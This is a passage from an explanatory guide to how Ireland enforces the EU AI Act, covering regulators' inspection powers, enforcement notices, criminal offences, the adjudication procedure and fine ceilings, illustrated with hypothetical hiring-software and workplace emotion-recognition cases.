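- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC)
- the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public services
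- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces.

The minister can add others to the list. Of the listed bodies, only Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission are also AI regulators. The consumer regulator isn't on the list, although the department counted it as one of the overlapping bodies in its note to Head 44.

Section 59 requires a rights body that requests the documentation for a high-risk system to tell the market surveillance authority. The Digital Omnibus has made this notice unnecessary, because such requests now go to that authority. The government could remove the requirement in its planned second Act.

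A rights body can also ask for a test if the documents aren't enough. For example, IHREC might receive documentation for the hiring software that describes its overall accuracy but not its accuracy for women who have taken maternity leave. IHREC would send the Workplace Relations Commission a request explaining why it suspected an infringement, and the Workplace Relations Commission would have the software tested and share the results.

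Whether the regulator can refuse is less clear. Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, the regulator must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body that asked for it. Section 59 of the Irish Act instead requires the regulator to "consider" the request, tell the body what it proposes to do, and organise a test if it has proposed one. The government likewise wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the regulator must arrange testing "where required". Head 44 of the General Scheme would also have let a regulator decline, but only with reasons and within a reasonable time. The Irish Act drops both conditions. If a regulator did refuse, IHREC could rely on Article 77, because EU law takes precedence over the Irish Act.

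### Inspections

All the regulators except the Central Bank, which has its own powers, can appoint authorised officers under section 68. An officer must show proof of appointment and identification to any affected person who asks. Officers can bring the police with them.

Under section 70, an officer can:

- enter and search premises or vehicles where they reasonably suspect there is an AI product within their regulator's field, or records about one
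- secure a room or computer to inspect later
- copy records, and require staff to hand over passwords
- take away products and records if they suspect a breach
- require free samples for testing
- require anyone to provide information about a product, or about who owns a website.

Officers don't need a warrant to enter business premises. Head 52 of the Scheme would have let them enter "at all reasonable times", and mentioned force only in connection with a warrant. Section 70 removes the limit on timing and lets officers use reasonable force if necessary. If someone stops them from entering, they can ask the District Court for a warrant, and a careful officer would probably do that before forcing a door.

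Homes have more protection. An officer can enter one only with the occupier's consent or a District Court warrant. This matters more for AI than for most products, because a start-up's main office may be its founder's flat. To get a warrant, the officer must satisfy a judge, on oath or affirmation, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the home contains relevant information, products or evidence. The warrant lasts up to a month and covers repeated visits.

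Officers also need a District Court warrant to enter premises for a joint investigation with the European Commission or another member state, even if the premises are an ordinary office.

#### Test purchases and remote inspections

Officers can buy products or obtain samples without revealing who they are. An officer from the Workplace Relations Commission could pose as a small employer, open an account with the hiring software, and submit pairs of CVs identical except for a two-year career gap. If the software consistently ranked the CVs with gaps lower, the officer would have evidence of how it treated real applicants. The company couldn't supply a specially adjusted version for the test, because it wouldn't know the customer was an inspector.

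The Scheme expressly allowed officers to reverse-engineer such samples, or take them apart to work out how they function. Section 70 refers instead to "inspection, testing and technical analysis", which probably covers reverse-engineering.

Regulators can do much of this work without a visit, because the EU AI Act lets them carry out inspections and obtain samples remotely. The department's note to Head 38 gives examples such as interviewing staff by video call, directing an employee with a camera around a site, and connecting to the software online to test it. Remote inspection would save small regulators time and travel, but it works badly when a company has something to hide, because the employee holding the camera can avoid showing it.

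#### Protections for companies and staff

Companies can't refuse to hand over material simply because it is confidential, but they can protect legal advice. If an officer and a company disagree about whether a document is privileged, the officer can take it as long as nobody reads it until the High Court has decided. The officer has 30 working days to apply to the court.

If an officer requires a person to make a statement or admission, prosecutors generally can't use it against that person in a criminal case. Exceptions include prosecutions for perjury and for obstructing an officer. The protection doesn't cover proceedings for administrative fines, so an employee's answers could still help a regulator build a case against the company.

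### Training data and source code

Section 58 requires a provider to give a regulator its documentation and the data it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The regulator doesn't have to try anything else first. It can get the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote, only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions in Article 74 of the EU AI Act:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.
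2. It has exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

The department called this a "last-resort investigative tool". Source code can be a software company's most valuable secret, and each person who sees it increases the risk of a leak. It is also often less informative than it sounds, because the behaviour of modern AI systems depends largely on patterns learned from data. Nobody could find a bias against career gaps just by reading the code, and the test with paired CVs would reveal it much faster. The code would be more useful if an officer suspected that programmers had written a rule to reject certain applicants, or that the documentation described a different system.

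The inspection powers in section 70 complicate this. They cover "records", defined to include algorithms, code and software, and don't mention the two conditions. An officer could therefore try to demand source code during a search without testing the system first. For a high-risk system, the company would have a strong argument that the EU conditions still apply.

### Orders to fix, withdraw or destroy a system

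An inspector who finds a problem has five main options. All but the forfeiture order, which requires a judge, are the inspector's own decision.

| Order | When it is available | What it can require | Appeal court | Time to appeal | Does it stand during an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contravention notice (s. 71) | Suspected breach of certain duties, including those on high-risk AI and transparency | Fix the breach; keep the product off the market; withdraw, recall or destroy it | District Court | 14 working days | No |
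| Prohibition notice (s. 72) | Suspected prohibited practice, or a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests | Stop supply until the problem is fixed, or permanently; withdraw, recall, destroy or hand over the product | District Court | 7 working days | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
| Seizure (s. 73) | The product appears to present a risk | Seize and destroy or otherwise dispose of the product | District, Circuit or High Court, depending on the product's value | 14 working days | Yes, unless the court suspends it, but destruction normally has to wait |
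| Forfeiture order (s. 74) | The product endangers health and safety even when people store and use it properly | Transfer the product to the regulator, usually for disposal or destruction | Circuit Court | None set in section 74 | Yes, unless the District Court delays it |
| Content-removal notice (s. 75) | A serious risk that nothing else can effectively eliminate | Remove online content about the product; display a warning; if that fails, restrict access to the site | High Court | 14 working days | Yes, unless the court suspends it |

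The **contravention notice** is for ordinary breaches. If a shop's chatbot didn't tell customers they were talking to a machine, an officer could order the shop to add a message saying so. The shop would have almost three weeks to appeal before the notice took effect. After adding the message, the shop would confirm in writing that it had done so. An officer who was satisfied would then have a month to acknowledge this.

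The Scheme would have allowed these notices for any breach of the EU AI Act. Section 71 limits them to breaches of Articles 16, 23, 24, 26 and 50 and one paragraph of Article 27. The first four cover the main duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems, and Article 50 covers transparency. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights and to send the regulator the results. Oddly, Section 71 covers only the duty to send the results, so an officer can't serve a notice simply because a deployer never did the assessment. But the officer could still demand the results, which the deployer couldn't supply without doing the assessment.

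The **prohibition notice** is for banned uses and dangerous systems, and it can take effect as soon as the company receives it. Under Head 56 of the Scheme, a notice without immediate effect would not have taken effect until any appeal was decided, but section 72 of the Irish Act brings it into effect once the seven working days for appealing have passed, unless the notice specifies a later date or the court suspends it. A company that wants to keep selling its product therefore has to ask for a suspension as well as appeal.

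If the company ignores a prohibition notice, officers can withdraw or destroy the product and charge the company for the cost. The regulator can also ask the High Court for an order to enforce the notice. Head 57 of the Scheme would have allowed court orders for contravention notices too, but the Irish Act enforces those notices only through criminal prosecution.

The other three orders come from product safety law and fit software less well. **Seizure** suits physical goods such as talking dolls, but it achieves little against hiring software that runs on a server in another country, because taking one copy doesn't stop the others. Which court hears an appeal also depends on the product's "estimated value", which might be €50 a month to a customer and millions to the company that built it. The Scheme allowed seizure only to enforce a prohibition notice, but section 73 lets an officer seize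 a risky product without serving a notice first.

**Forfeiture** is narrower, because it covers only danger to health and safety. A court couldn't order hiring software forfeited just because it discriminated.

A **content-removal notice** can indirectly restrict an online service. It first requires the company to remove content that refers to the product, such as an advertisement or app store listing, or to display a warning. If the company doesn't comply, the notice can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. For most online AI, a prohibition notice against the provider would be simpler.

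### Criminal offences

Section 121 groups the offences into three levels. A Class A fine is at most €5,000.

| Offence | Maximum in the District Court | Maximum after a jury trial |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructing an officer or, without reasonable excuse, ignoring an officer's demand; ignoring a content-removal notice; destroying evidence that an adjudicator wants; giving an adjudicator false information; certain leaks of confidential information | Class A fine and 12 months in prison | €250,000 and five years in prison |
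| Failing to comply with an adjudicator's direction; breaching the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Class A fine and six months in prison | €50,000 and five years in prison |
| Refusing access to documents, data or source code under section 58; ignoring a contravention or prohibition notice | Class A fine and six months in prison | No jury trial |

Criminal penalties don't always match the seriousness of the conduct. A company that ignores an order to stop using a banned AI system risks a fine of €5,000, while one that ignores an order to take down a web page risks a fine of €250,000. Refusing a regulator's request for training data under section 58 carries at most six months in prison, but refusing an inspector's demand for the same data under section 70 carries up to five years, so regulators may prefer to have an inspector ask for it.

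The Scheme also made ignoring a notice punishable by up to a Class A fine and six months in prison. But it set no penalty for obstructing an officer, which Head 52 banned, or for refusing access to source code under Head 38. The Irish Act added both penalties.

A director, manager, company secretary or other officer can be personally guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent, connivance or approval, or because of their wilful neglect. If a manager told staff to wipe a server during an inspection, prosecutors could charge both the company and the manager. Section 122 gives a defence to anyone who can show they made "all reasonable efforts" to comply. A small firm might use it if a supplier had lost the data the regulator wanted and the firm had tried everything to recover it.

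The regulator can prosecute less serious cases itself in the District Court, but it must start them within 12 months of the alleged offence. A company that loses normally pays the regulator's costs, including the cost of testing the product.

These offences mostly punish people who obstruct the regulators, disobey them or leak confidential information. Selling a prohibited AI system can lead to an administrative fine thousands of times larger than a Class A fine, but it isn't a crime under the Irish Act. The company commits a crime only if it then, for example, ignores a prohibition notice.

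Section 70 forbids people to give an inspector information they know is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, but it makes only obstruction and non-compliance criminal. A company that gives misleading answers can instead receive an administrative fine under Article 99 of the EU AI Act.

Two regulators have different arrangements. The consumer regulator's own procedure has additional offences. For example, disclosing an investigation report without permission carries a fine of up to €250,000 and up to five years in prison. The Central Bank can request training data under section 58, but section 129 excludes the Central Bank from the part of the Act that contains the penalties. If a bank refused a request, the Central Bank would probably have to rely on its powers under financial law.

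## How does a suspected breach become a fine?

Under Part 6 of the Irish Act, an inspector first sends the company a notice of the suspected breach. An independent adjudicator then decides whether the breach happened and how large the fine should be. The regulator must adopt that decision, and the High Court must confirm it before the company owes anything. The fixed time limits add up to 79 working days, almost 16 weeks, but most stages have no limit, so a contested case will probably take well over a year.

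The procedure covers every regulator except the Central Bank and the consumer regulator, which have their own.

Suppose a call centre in Limerick installs software that listens to staff phone calls and scores each worker's mood for managers. The software has no medical or safety purpose, so it probably breaks the ban on emotion recognition at work. An employee complains to the Workplace Relations Commission, which sends an inspector. The inspector can stop the practice at once with a prohibition notice. An adjudicator sets the fine separately, but can't order the company to end the breach. Head 88 of the Scheme would have given adjudicators that power.

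### From the first notice to an adjudicator

Under section 79, the inspector serves a notice of suspected non-compliance. It sets out the suspected breach, the grounds for suspicion and the information behind them, and gives the call centre a deadline to reply, which the inspector sets and can extend. If new evidence emerges, the inspector can send a supplemental notice, and the call centre can reply to that too. If the inspector no longer suspects the call centre, they must tell it so in writing, which ends the matter.

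The Workplace Relations Commission can publish the notice on its website immediately if it leaves out personal data. A company's name isn't personal data, so customers could read the accusation months before anyone has decided whether it is true. Section 81 also lets the Commission publish a later withdrawal but doesn't require it to, which seems hard on a company that did nothing wrong.

If the inspector still believes there was a breach after reading the reply, the next step is a referral for adjudication, which needs the Commission's consent. The referral goes to the AI Office of Ireland, which must assign an adjudicator "as soon as practicable". The Office keeps a numbered register of adjudicators, and under Schedule 2 it must assign the next one who is free. This is a good safeguard because nobody can steer a case towards an adjudicator with a reputation for being strict or lenient.

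The rota also limits how many cases can run at once, because it skips adjudicators who already have a case. With four adjudicators on the register, a fifth case would have to wait until one of the first four ended.

The Commission then sends its file to the adjudicator and the call centre. The file contains the evidence, copies of any notices, a summary of the call centre's replies and the inspector's view of how well the call centre cooperated. The Commission can black out parts of the call centre's copy to protect other people's rights or commercially sensitive information. Section 84 doesn't require it to remove the same parts from the adjudicator's copy, so the adjudicator could read evidence that the call centre has had no chance to answer. A careful adjudicator wouldn't rely on that evidence, because the High Court can annul a decision reached without fair procedures.

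### Evidence and hearings

The adjudicator gives the call centre 30 working days, or about six weeks, to make written submissions. Lynch and Davis wrote "thirty days" in their briefing, but the text published by the Oireachtas specifies working days. The adjudicator can extend the period by any amount. The Scheme would have capped an extension at 15 days.

The adjudicator can order either side to answer questions or produce records, and can ask anyone else for information. In this case the obvious company to ask is the software's supplier, whose logs would show which features the call centre used. The supplier would have to pay its own costs of replying, and both sides could comment on what it sent.

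The company might say it had switched off the mood scores and used the software only to transcribe calls, while two former supervisors say managers discussed the scores every week. If written evidence can't settle the dispute, the adjudicator "may" hold an oral hearing under section 91. Head 82 of the Scheme would have required one if the company asked. Even under section 91, refusing a hearing when the case depends on whether witnesses are telling the truth would give the company a strong ground of appeal.

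A hearing would look a lot like a trial. Schedule 1 makes it public unless special circumstances justify privacy. The adjudicator can take evidence on oath and must follow the rules of evidence, and each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. The government wrote in the Oireachtas explanatory memorandum that the framework for evidence "mirrors court-based standards".

Either side can also ask the adjudicator to refer a question of law to the High Court. The call centre might argue that its software measured tiredness, which the EU AI Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion. A referral would pause the case until the court answered. Because this is EU law, the High Court could ask the Court of Justice of the EU, which usually takes more than a year to reply.

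Each side pays its own costs, whatever the result. Under the Scheme, an adjudicator could have ordered a company or regulator that behaved improperly to pay costs.

### The finding, and the regulator's power to decline it

The adjudicator decides whether the breach more likely than not took place. This is the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, and it is easier to meet than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Earlier adjudications count as relevant material if the High Court has confirmed them, so a body of precedent should build up.

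If the adjudicator finds a breach, they also set the fine, within ceilings that come from EU law. The regulator and the company must first have a chance to make written submissions on the amount. The Scheme required the adjudicator to send both sides the decision on the breach, then gave the regulator 15 working days to make submissions and the company another 15 after that. The Irish Act lets the adjudicator set the period and doesn't expressly require the company to see the reasons for the decision before it argues about the fine.

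At this stage, the written finding goes to the Workplace Relations Commission, not the call centre. Under section 102, the Commission has 14 working days to adopt or decline it. The Commission can decline only if it isn't satisfied that a breach occurred, so it can't reject a finding because it wanted a larger fine. If the adjudicator finds no breach, the Commission must accept that result.

This step is new. Under Head 90 of the Scheme, the regulator had seven days to pass the decision to the company and could not block it. The government's explanatory memorandum doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that the regulator has to defend the decision in court and shouldn't have to defend one it thinks is wrong. But the Commission will already have agreed to the referral, so it should seldom change its mind. The danger is that a regulator under pressure could quietly drop a case it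 had won, because section 103 provides for publishing only the findings that the regulator adopts.

Once the Commission adopts the finding, it sends the call centre the full record and can publish it, even though the High Court hasn't yet confirmed the fine. Until publication, section 104 forbids the call centre to tell "any other person" about the notice without the Commission's permission. The maximum penalty for breaking this ban is €250,000 and five years in prison. Read literally, the ban covers the call centre's solicitor, whom it needs to consult before the appeal deadline. A court is unlikely to punish a company for taking legal advice, but the Commission could remove the doubt by giving permission in the notice.

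Section 97 would also restrict the employees. If one of them sued the call centre, anyone who had received certain documents through the adjudication couldn't use them in court until the High Court had confirmed the result. These include documents that the company prepared only for the investigation. The same wording appears to apply to the company's own appeal. That can't be the intention, because section 108 requires an appellant to give the court all the evidence it relies on.

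### Appeal or confirmation in the High Court

The call centre has 28 working days to appeal. If it doesn't, the Workplace Relations Commission must ask the High Court to confirm the adjudication. The judge's powers are much narrower then than in an appeal.

| | If the company appeals (s. 108) | If it doesn't appeal (ss. 111–112) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The court can correct a serious and significant error | The court must accept the adjudicator's findings as final |
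| Law | The court can correct a serious and significant error | Only an error that is obvious from the record and destroys the basis of the decision |
| Several small errors | Enough if together they amount to a serious and significant one | Not a ground |
| Unfair procedure | A ground for annulment | Not a separate ground |
| New evidence | Possible | Not possible |
| The fine | The court can substitute its own decision | The court can reduce a fine that is manifestly disproportionate or higher than it needs to be |

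So if the adjudicator wrongly believed the two supervisors, the call centre has to appeal to correct the mistake. A company that doesn't appeal within 28 working days can argue almost nothing afterwards except that the fine is far too high. The High Court can extend the deadline only if there are exceptional reasons and the delay was outside the company's control.

A company that appeals must state all its grounds and supply its evidence at the start. The appeal could also end in a larger fine, because the power to substitute another decision seems wide enough to allow one. The High Court's decision is normally final. An appeal to the Court of Appeal needs the High Court's permission and a point of law of exceptional public importance.

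Before applying for confirmation, the Commission must ask whether the company consents. If the company consents, the application can go ahead without it taking part. After confirmation, the Commission can enforce the fine like any other court debt. The money goes to the state, not the Commission.

### Adding up the time

| Stage | Fixed limit |
|---|---|
| Investigation | None |
| Company's reply to the first notice | None; the inspector sets the period |
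| Referral and assignment of an adjudicator | None |
| Written submissions to the adjudicator | 30 working days, or longer if the adjudicator allows |
| Further evidence, hearing, questions of law | None |
| Submissions on the fine | None; the adjudicator sets the period |
| Adjudicator's finding | None |
| Regulator's decision to adopt or decline | 14 working days |
| Company's time to appeal | 28 working days |
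| Regulator's application to the High Court | None |
| Notice of the application to the company | 7 working days |
| High Court hearing and decision | None |

Of the 79 working days, 58 are for the company to make submissions and decide whether to appeal. The other 21 are the most the regulator can take.

The call centre's case would last roughly 55 weeks from the first notice, not counting the investigation. This estimate includes the fixed periods and assumes that the inspector allows six weeks for a reply, the Office takes four weeks to find an adjudicator, the adjudicator takes four months after receiving submissions, and the High Court takes three months to deal with an unopposed application. It also assumes that nobody appeals or refers a question of law.

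The lack of a deadline for the adjudicator's finding matters most, because every later step has to wait for that finding. The Office could partly fix this without new legislation, since section 93 lets it make rules on how adjudications run.

### Why Ireland doesn't let regulators simply impose fines

The government gave no constitutional reasons for the procedure in its memorandum, but the history of similar Irish laws makes them fairly clear. Article 34 of the Irish Constitution reserves the administration of justice to judges sitting in courts. Article 37 lets other people exercise "limited functions and powers of a judicial nature", but never in criminal matters. Deciding that a company broke the law and ordering it to pay millions of euro is very like a judge's work. Irish governments were therefore wary for decades of letting regulators impose fines, and many regulators had to prosecute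 companies instead.

In a 1960 case, the Supreme Court held that a disciplinary committee's power to strike solicitors off the register had consequences too serious for the power to be "limited". Later laws dealt with the problem by leaving the last step to a judge. Under the Medical Practitioners Act 1978, for example, the doctors' regulator could decide to strike off a doctor, but the High Court still had to confirm the decision if the doctor didn't appeal. Part 6 of the Irish Act works in much the same way.

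The most important recent case involved the Workplace Relations Commission. Tomasz Zalewski, a shop worker, claimed unfair dismissal. When he arrived for a hearing in December 2016, he learned that the adjudication officer had already rejected his claim without hearing any evidence from him. He challenged the whole adjudication system. In *Zalewski v Adjudication Officer* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Commission's adjudication officers were administering justice and, by a narrow majority, that Article 37 allowed them to do so. But the court struck down the rule that all their hearings must be private, and found it unconstitutional that the law did not provide for evidence on oath.

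*Zalewski* gave anyone designing a system of fines good reason to make the decision-maker independent and the hearings fair. The public hearings, oaths and cross-examination in Schedule 1 closely match those aims. High Court confirmation adds a second protection, because a judge makes the order that binds the company even if the adjudicator's powers exceed what Article 37 allows.

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment modelled nearly every Head in this Part of the Scheme on the Communications Regulation and Digital Hub Development Agency (Amendment) Act 2023, which created adjudicators for telecoms cases. The Competition (Amendment) Act 2022 had already introduced independent adjudicators for competition law. The Data Protection Act 2018 is simpler because it lets the Data Protection Commission decide on a fine itself, but the Circuit Court must still confirm it if the company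 doesn't appeal.

It is uncertain whether Part 6 would survive a constitutional challenge. A power to set fines of tens of millions of euro isn't obviously "limited", and a judge who must accept the adjudicator's findings of fact isn't retrying the case. In *Zalewski*, the Supreme Court found that adjudication officers were administering justice even though their awards needed a District Court order to be enforced. A company could also argue that such a large fine amounts to a criminal penalty, which Article 37 wouldn't allow. In 2016, however, the High Court rejected a former building society executive's constitutional challenge to the Central Bank's procedure.

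The new procedure is probably constitutional, since the High Court has a larger role than the District Court had in *Zalewski* and every company can bring a full appeal. The President signed the Bill without asking the Supreme Court for a ruling that would have settled the question, and the first company to face a very large fine will have a strong reason to raise it.

### Who the adjudicators are

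Under section 116, the minister sets the criteria for adjudicators, such as professional qualifications. The AI Office then nominates people who meet them. The minister must appoint each nominee unless the person fails the criteria or isn't independent enough. The minister must also set adjudicators' contract terms and daily rate of pay, with the consent of the public expenditure minister.

It isn't clear whether any adjudicators were in place by early December 2026. The Irish Act requires the Office to keep a register of them but doesn't require it to publish the register. If the register were empty, the Office would have nobody to assign to the call centre's case, which would stop at the referral.

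Several rules protect adjudicators from pressure. Inspectors can't serve as adjudicators. Only the government as a whole can remove an adjudicator, on grounds such as serious misconduct, ill health or a major conflict of interest. All adjudicators earn the same daily rate, and they must withdraw from a case if they believe they can't be independent.

The Irish Act omits other protections in the Scheme. Head 77 would have required fixed terms for adjudicators, non-renewable or renewable only on objective criteria. The Act lets the minister choose the length of each appointment and does not address renewal. An adjudicator who hopes for another term has some reason not to annoy the government, which could matter in a case against a public body. The Scheme would also have required adjudicators to disclose anything that might look like a conflict of interest, even if they felt able to be fair.

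The regulator pays the adjudicator, although it is one of the two sides in the case. The standard rate and the rota remove most of the danger that an adjudicator would favour the regulator to win more work. A greater worry is that section 119 pays the adjudicator for every working day from the assignment to the finding, whether or not there is anything to do. If the rate were €500 and the case lasted 120 working days, including six weeks waiting for submissions, the Workplace Relations Commission would pay €60,000. Adjudicators would earn more by working slowly, and a small regulator might avoid referring cases because of the cost.

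Adjudicators will also have little help. The Scheme provided for assistants, a Chief Adjudicator, and panels of three or more for some cases. The Irish Act contains none of these, so one person will have to make sense of technical evidence from a large company and its lawyers.

### No settlements, and fewer limits on judicial review

If the call centre switched off the software the day after the first notice, deleted the scores, admitted the breach and offered to pay €200,000, the Scheme provided two ways to end the case early.

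Under **Head 64**, the company could have offered a commitment, a promise to put the breach right. If the regulator accepted it, the regulator would have published it and taken no further step towards a fine as long as the company kept the promise. Under **Head 65**, the company and the regulator could have agreed a settlement that included a fine. An adjudicator would then have imposed the fine by consent, and the High Court would have confirmed it.

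Neither Head is in the Irish Act. Under the Act, the Workplace Relations Commission can drop a case or send it through the full procedure, but it can't agree a fine with the company. Informal deals remain possible because the Commission doesn't have to refer a case and can withdraw one before the finding. But a promise made in such a deal has no special legal force and might never become public. The company could speed up the case by admitting the breach and consenting to confirmation, though the case would still need an adjudicator.

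Removing settlements means that an employer that admits everything uses nearly as much of the system's capacity as one that fights every point. The argument for leaving them out is that a rich company can treat an agreed fine as a business expense, and a regulator short of money may accept too little. But the Scheme addressed much of this concern by involving an adjudicator and the High Court.

The Irish Act also omits the proposed limits on judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was right. Head 97 would have made an appeal the only way to challenge an adjudication, and Head 104 dealt separately with judicial review. Part 6 of the Act has no equivalent of either.

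The call centre could therefore go to court before the adjudicator had decided anything, perhaps to argue that the Commission was wrong to consent to the referral. The ordinary time limit for applying is three months, and judges often refuse such applications when the company can appeal later. Even an unsuccessful application could delay a case for a long time. But it may be better for a company to raise a basic legal flaw early than after everyone has paid for a full adjudication.

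### The Central Bank and the consumer regulator

In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission, ComReg, Coimisiún na Meán and the Workplace Relations Commission were hoping to avoid the new procedure. The department recorded in its note to Head 59 that they thought their existing procedures might be more efficient. All four were ultimately included in Part 6.

The **Central Bank** uses the procedure it already applies to breaches of financial law. It can hold an inquiry and then impose the fines in the EU AI Act, along with its usual sanctions. It can also settle, because section 133 includes the provisions of the Central Bank Act 1942 on admitted breaches and agreements. A 2023 reform of that procedure requires the High Court to confirm the result. A bank that broke the transparency rules on its website could therefore agree a fine, while a phone company that did the same would have to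 go through an adjudication.

The **consumer regulator** decides cases itself. The government described this in its memorandum as using "existing" machinery, but section 136 inserts an entirely new part into the regulator's 2014 act. It works as follows:

1. An inspector investigates and writes a draft report. The company has 28 days to respond.
2. The inspector finishes the report, which can't recommend a fine or an amount.
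3. At least three members of the regulator consider it, not including any member who ordered the investigation. The company normally has another 28 days to make submissions.
4. The members decide on the balance of probabilities whether there was a breach and whether to impose a fine.
5. The company has at least 10 days to comment in writing on the amount, unless there is a hearing.
6. It then has 28 days to appeal, to the Circuit Court if the fine is €75,000 or less and otherwise to the High Court.

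If the company doesn't appeal, the decision needs the Circuit Court's confirmation, however large the fine. The court's test is close to the High Court's under Part 6, but if it finds the fine excessive, it can't reduce it and has to annul the decision or send it back.

These periods total 94 calendar days. This procedure should be quicker and cheaper than the one in Part 6, because the regulator doesn't have to wait for an outside adjudicator or pay for one. It is also less independent, because the same organisation investigates the company and decides whether to fine it.

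The consumer regulator's procedure also seems to have a serious gap. Section 134 lists the parts of the EU AI Act that the procedure covers, but the list omits Article 5, which bans certain AI practices. If a talking doll exploited a child's age to cause serious harm, the regulator apparently couldn't use this procedure to fine the manufacturer for breaking that ban. The omission looks like a mistake, because the same part of the Act sets a maximum fine for prohibited practices.

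### Is the delay worth it?

Before any appeal, the call centre can argue its case at least three times, first to the inspector, then to the adjudicator, and again on the amount of the fine. Someone outside the regulator decides whether the call centre broke the law, and a judge makes the final decision. These protections are reasonable when a fine could threaten a business's survival. They also benefit regulators, because a court might overturn a fine years later if the procedure behind it were weaker.

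The delay does less harm than it might because the inspector can protect staff by stopping the emotion recognition on the first day. But a company has less reason to obey the law before an inspector arrives if it expects a fine to take two years and there is a fair chance that a small regulator will never pay for an adjudicator.

Much of the likely delay is not needed to make the process fair or constitutional. The government could reduce it in its planned second Act by restoring settlements, setting a deadline for findings, letting adjudicators take more than one case and paying them for the days they work. The call centre would still be entitled to a hearing and an appeal, and a judge would still be involved.

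## How large can the fines be?

An Irish adjudicator can fine a large company that engages in a prohibited practice up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. Small companies face the lower of the two figures, and public bodies cannot be fined more than €1 million. Companies may pay much less than they are fined. By early 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed more than €4 billion in data protection fines and collected about €20 million.

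### The three ceilings

The amounts come from Article 99 of the EU AI Act, and section 105 of the Irish Act adopts them by reference.

| Breach | Ceiling for a large company |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Listed duties of providers, importers, distributors, deployers and notified bodies; transparency duties | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
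| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |

Breaches of the rules on training data in Article 10 fall in the 3% tier, because providers of high-risk systems have to follow those rules under Article 16, which is in that tier. Lynch and Davis wrongly put breaches of "requirements on data" in the 7% tier, in a table they took from a 2024 paper by the parliament's library. The mistake probably goes back to the European Commission's first proposal in 2021, which did put data requirements in the top tier. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million in the 3% tier and €140 million in the 7% tier.

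The 3% tier covers only listed duties. The Digital Omnibus added two to the list, both in Article 25, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. One requires a provider to cooperate when another company takes over its role, for instance by substantially changing the system. The other requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components.

Article 99's three tiers still omit some important duties, including the duty in Article 73 to report serious incidents. Section 100 of the Irish Act ties an adjudicator's fines to breaches listed in those tiers, so a provider of hiring software might face no fine for hiding an incident unless it also broke a listed duty. This fits badly with Article 99(1), which requires member states to have penalties or other enforcement measures for any infringement. For the systems that the EU AI Office supervises,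 the Digital Omnibus lets the Office fine companies for breaking any applicable provision.

The consumer regulator's own procedure covers Article 73, but the limits the Oireachtas wrote into it refer only to the tiers in Article 99. A large toy company that hid a serious incident could therefore receive a fine with no stated maximum. The fine would still have to be proportionate, and a court would probably use the 3% tier as a guide.

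The lowest tier applies to several kinds of reply, including answers to inspectors, replies to a notice of suspected non-compliance, and a company's comments when a regulator proposes to stop a real-world test. Its fines are for bad answers, while failing to answer is usually a criminal matter. The consumer regulator again has wider powers, and can fine people, including a company's current and former staff, who don't correct a failure to comply with certain demands. Someone who isn't the target of the investigation must first receive a written notice that states the maximum fine, which for an individual would be €7.5 million.

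### What the percentages mean for a company

A fixed amount and a percentage work very differently at different sizes. These are the ceilings for four invented companies.

| Company | Turnover | Prohibited practice | Most other duties | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |
| Large | €200 million | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
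| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Small | €10 million | €700,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |

For the second company, 7% of turnover would be only €14 million, so the fixed amount of €35 million applies. For large companies, the percentage sets the maximum fine only when turnover is above €500 million in the top two tiers or €750 million in the lowest. Below those thresholds, the maximum is fixed, so it is a larger share of turnover for companies with lower turnover. A fine of €35 million would be 17.5% of the second company's turnover.

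Under Article 99(6), the maximum fine for small and medium-sized enterprises is the lower figure instead. To qualify, a company needs fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million, according to the Council of the European Union. Companies in the same group normally count together, so the 40-person Dublin office of a large American corporation would not normally qualify.

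The Digital Omnibus extended part of this relief to **small mid-caps**, which are too large for the first definition but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. The new Article 99(6a) gives them the lower figure in the 3% and 1% tiers, but not for prohibited practices. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that these companies have similar difficulties with paperwork to smaller companies and shouldn't suddenly face the rules for large enterprises.

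The sudden change therefore remains in the top tier. A company with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million faces a fine of at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it grows to 260 employees and stays that size for two years, it stops being a medium-sized enterprise and its maximum fine rises to €35 million, even if its turnover hasn't changed. Having twenty more employees seems a weak reason to raise the maximum tenfold for the same conduct, though an adjudicator can still set a much lower fine.

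Section 105 of the Irish Act predates Article 99(6a) and doesn't mention it, but a mid-cap can still rely on the new rule because EU law takes precedence.

Read literally, Article 99(6) also sets the maximum fine at zero for a start-up that had no turnover in the previous financial year, even if it had raised €30 million from investors, because the lower figure would be seven per cent of zero. An inspector could still order the company to stop, and ignoring the order would be a crime. But the fines, which are supposed to be the main deterrent, wouldn't apply to a type of company that is common in AI.

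#### Whose turnover counts

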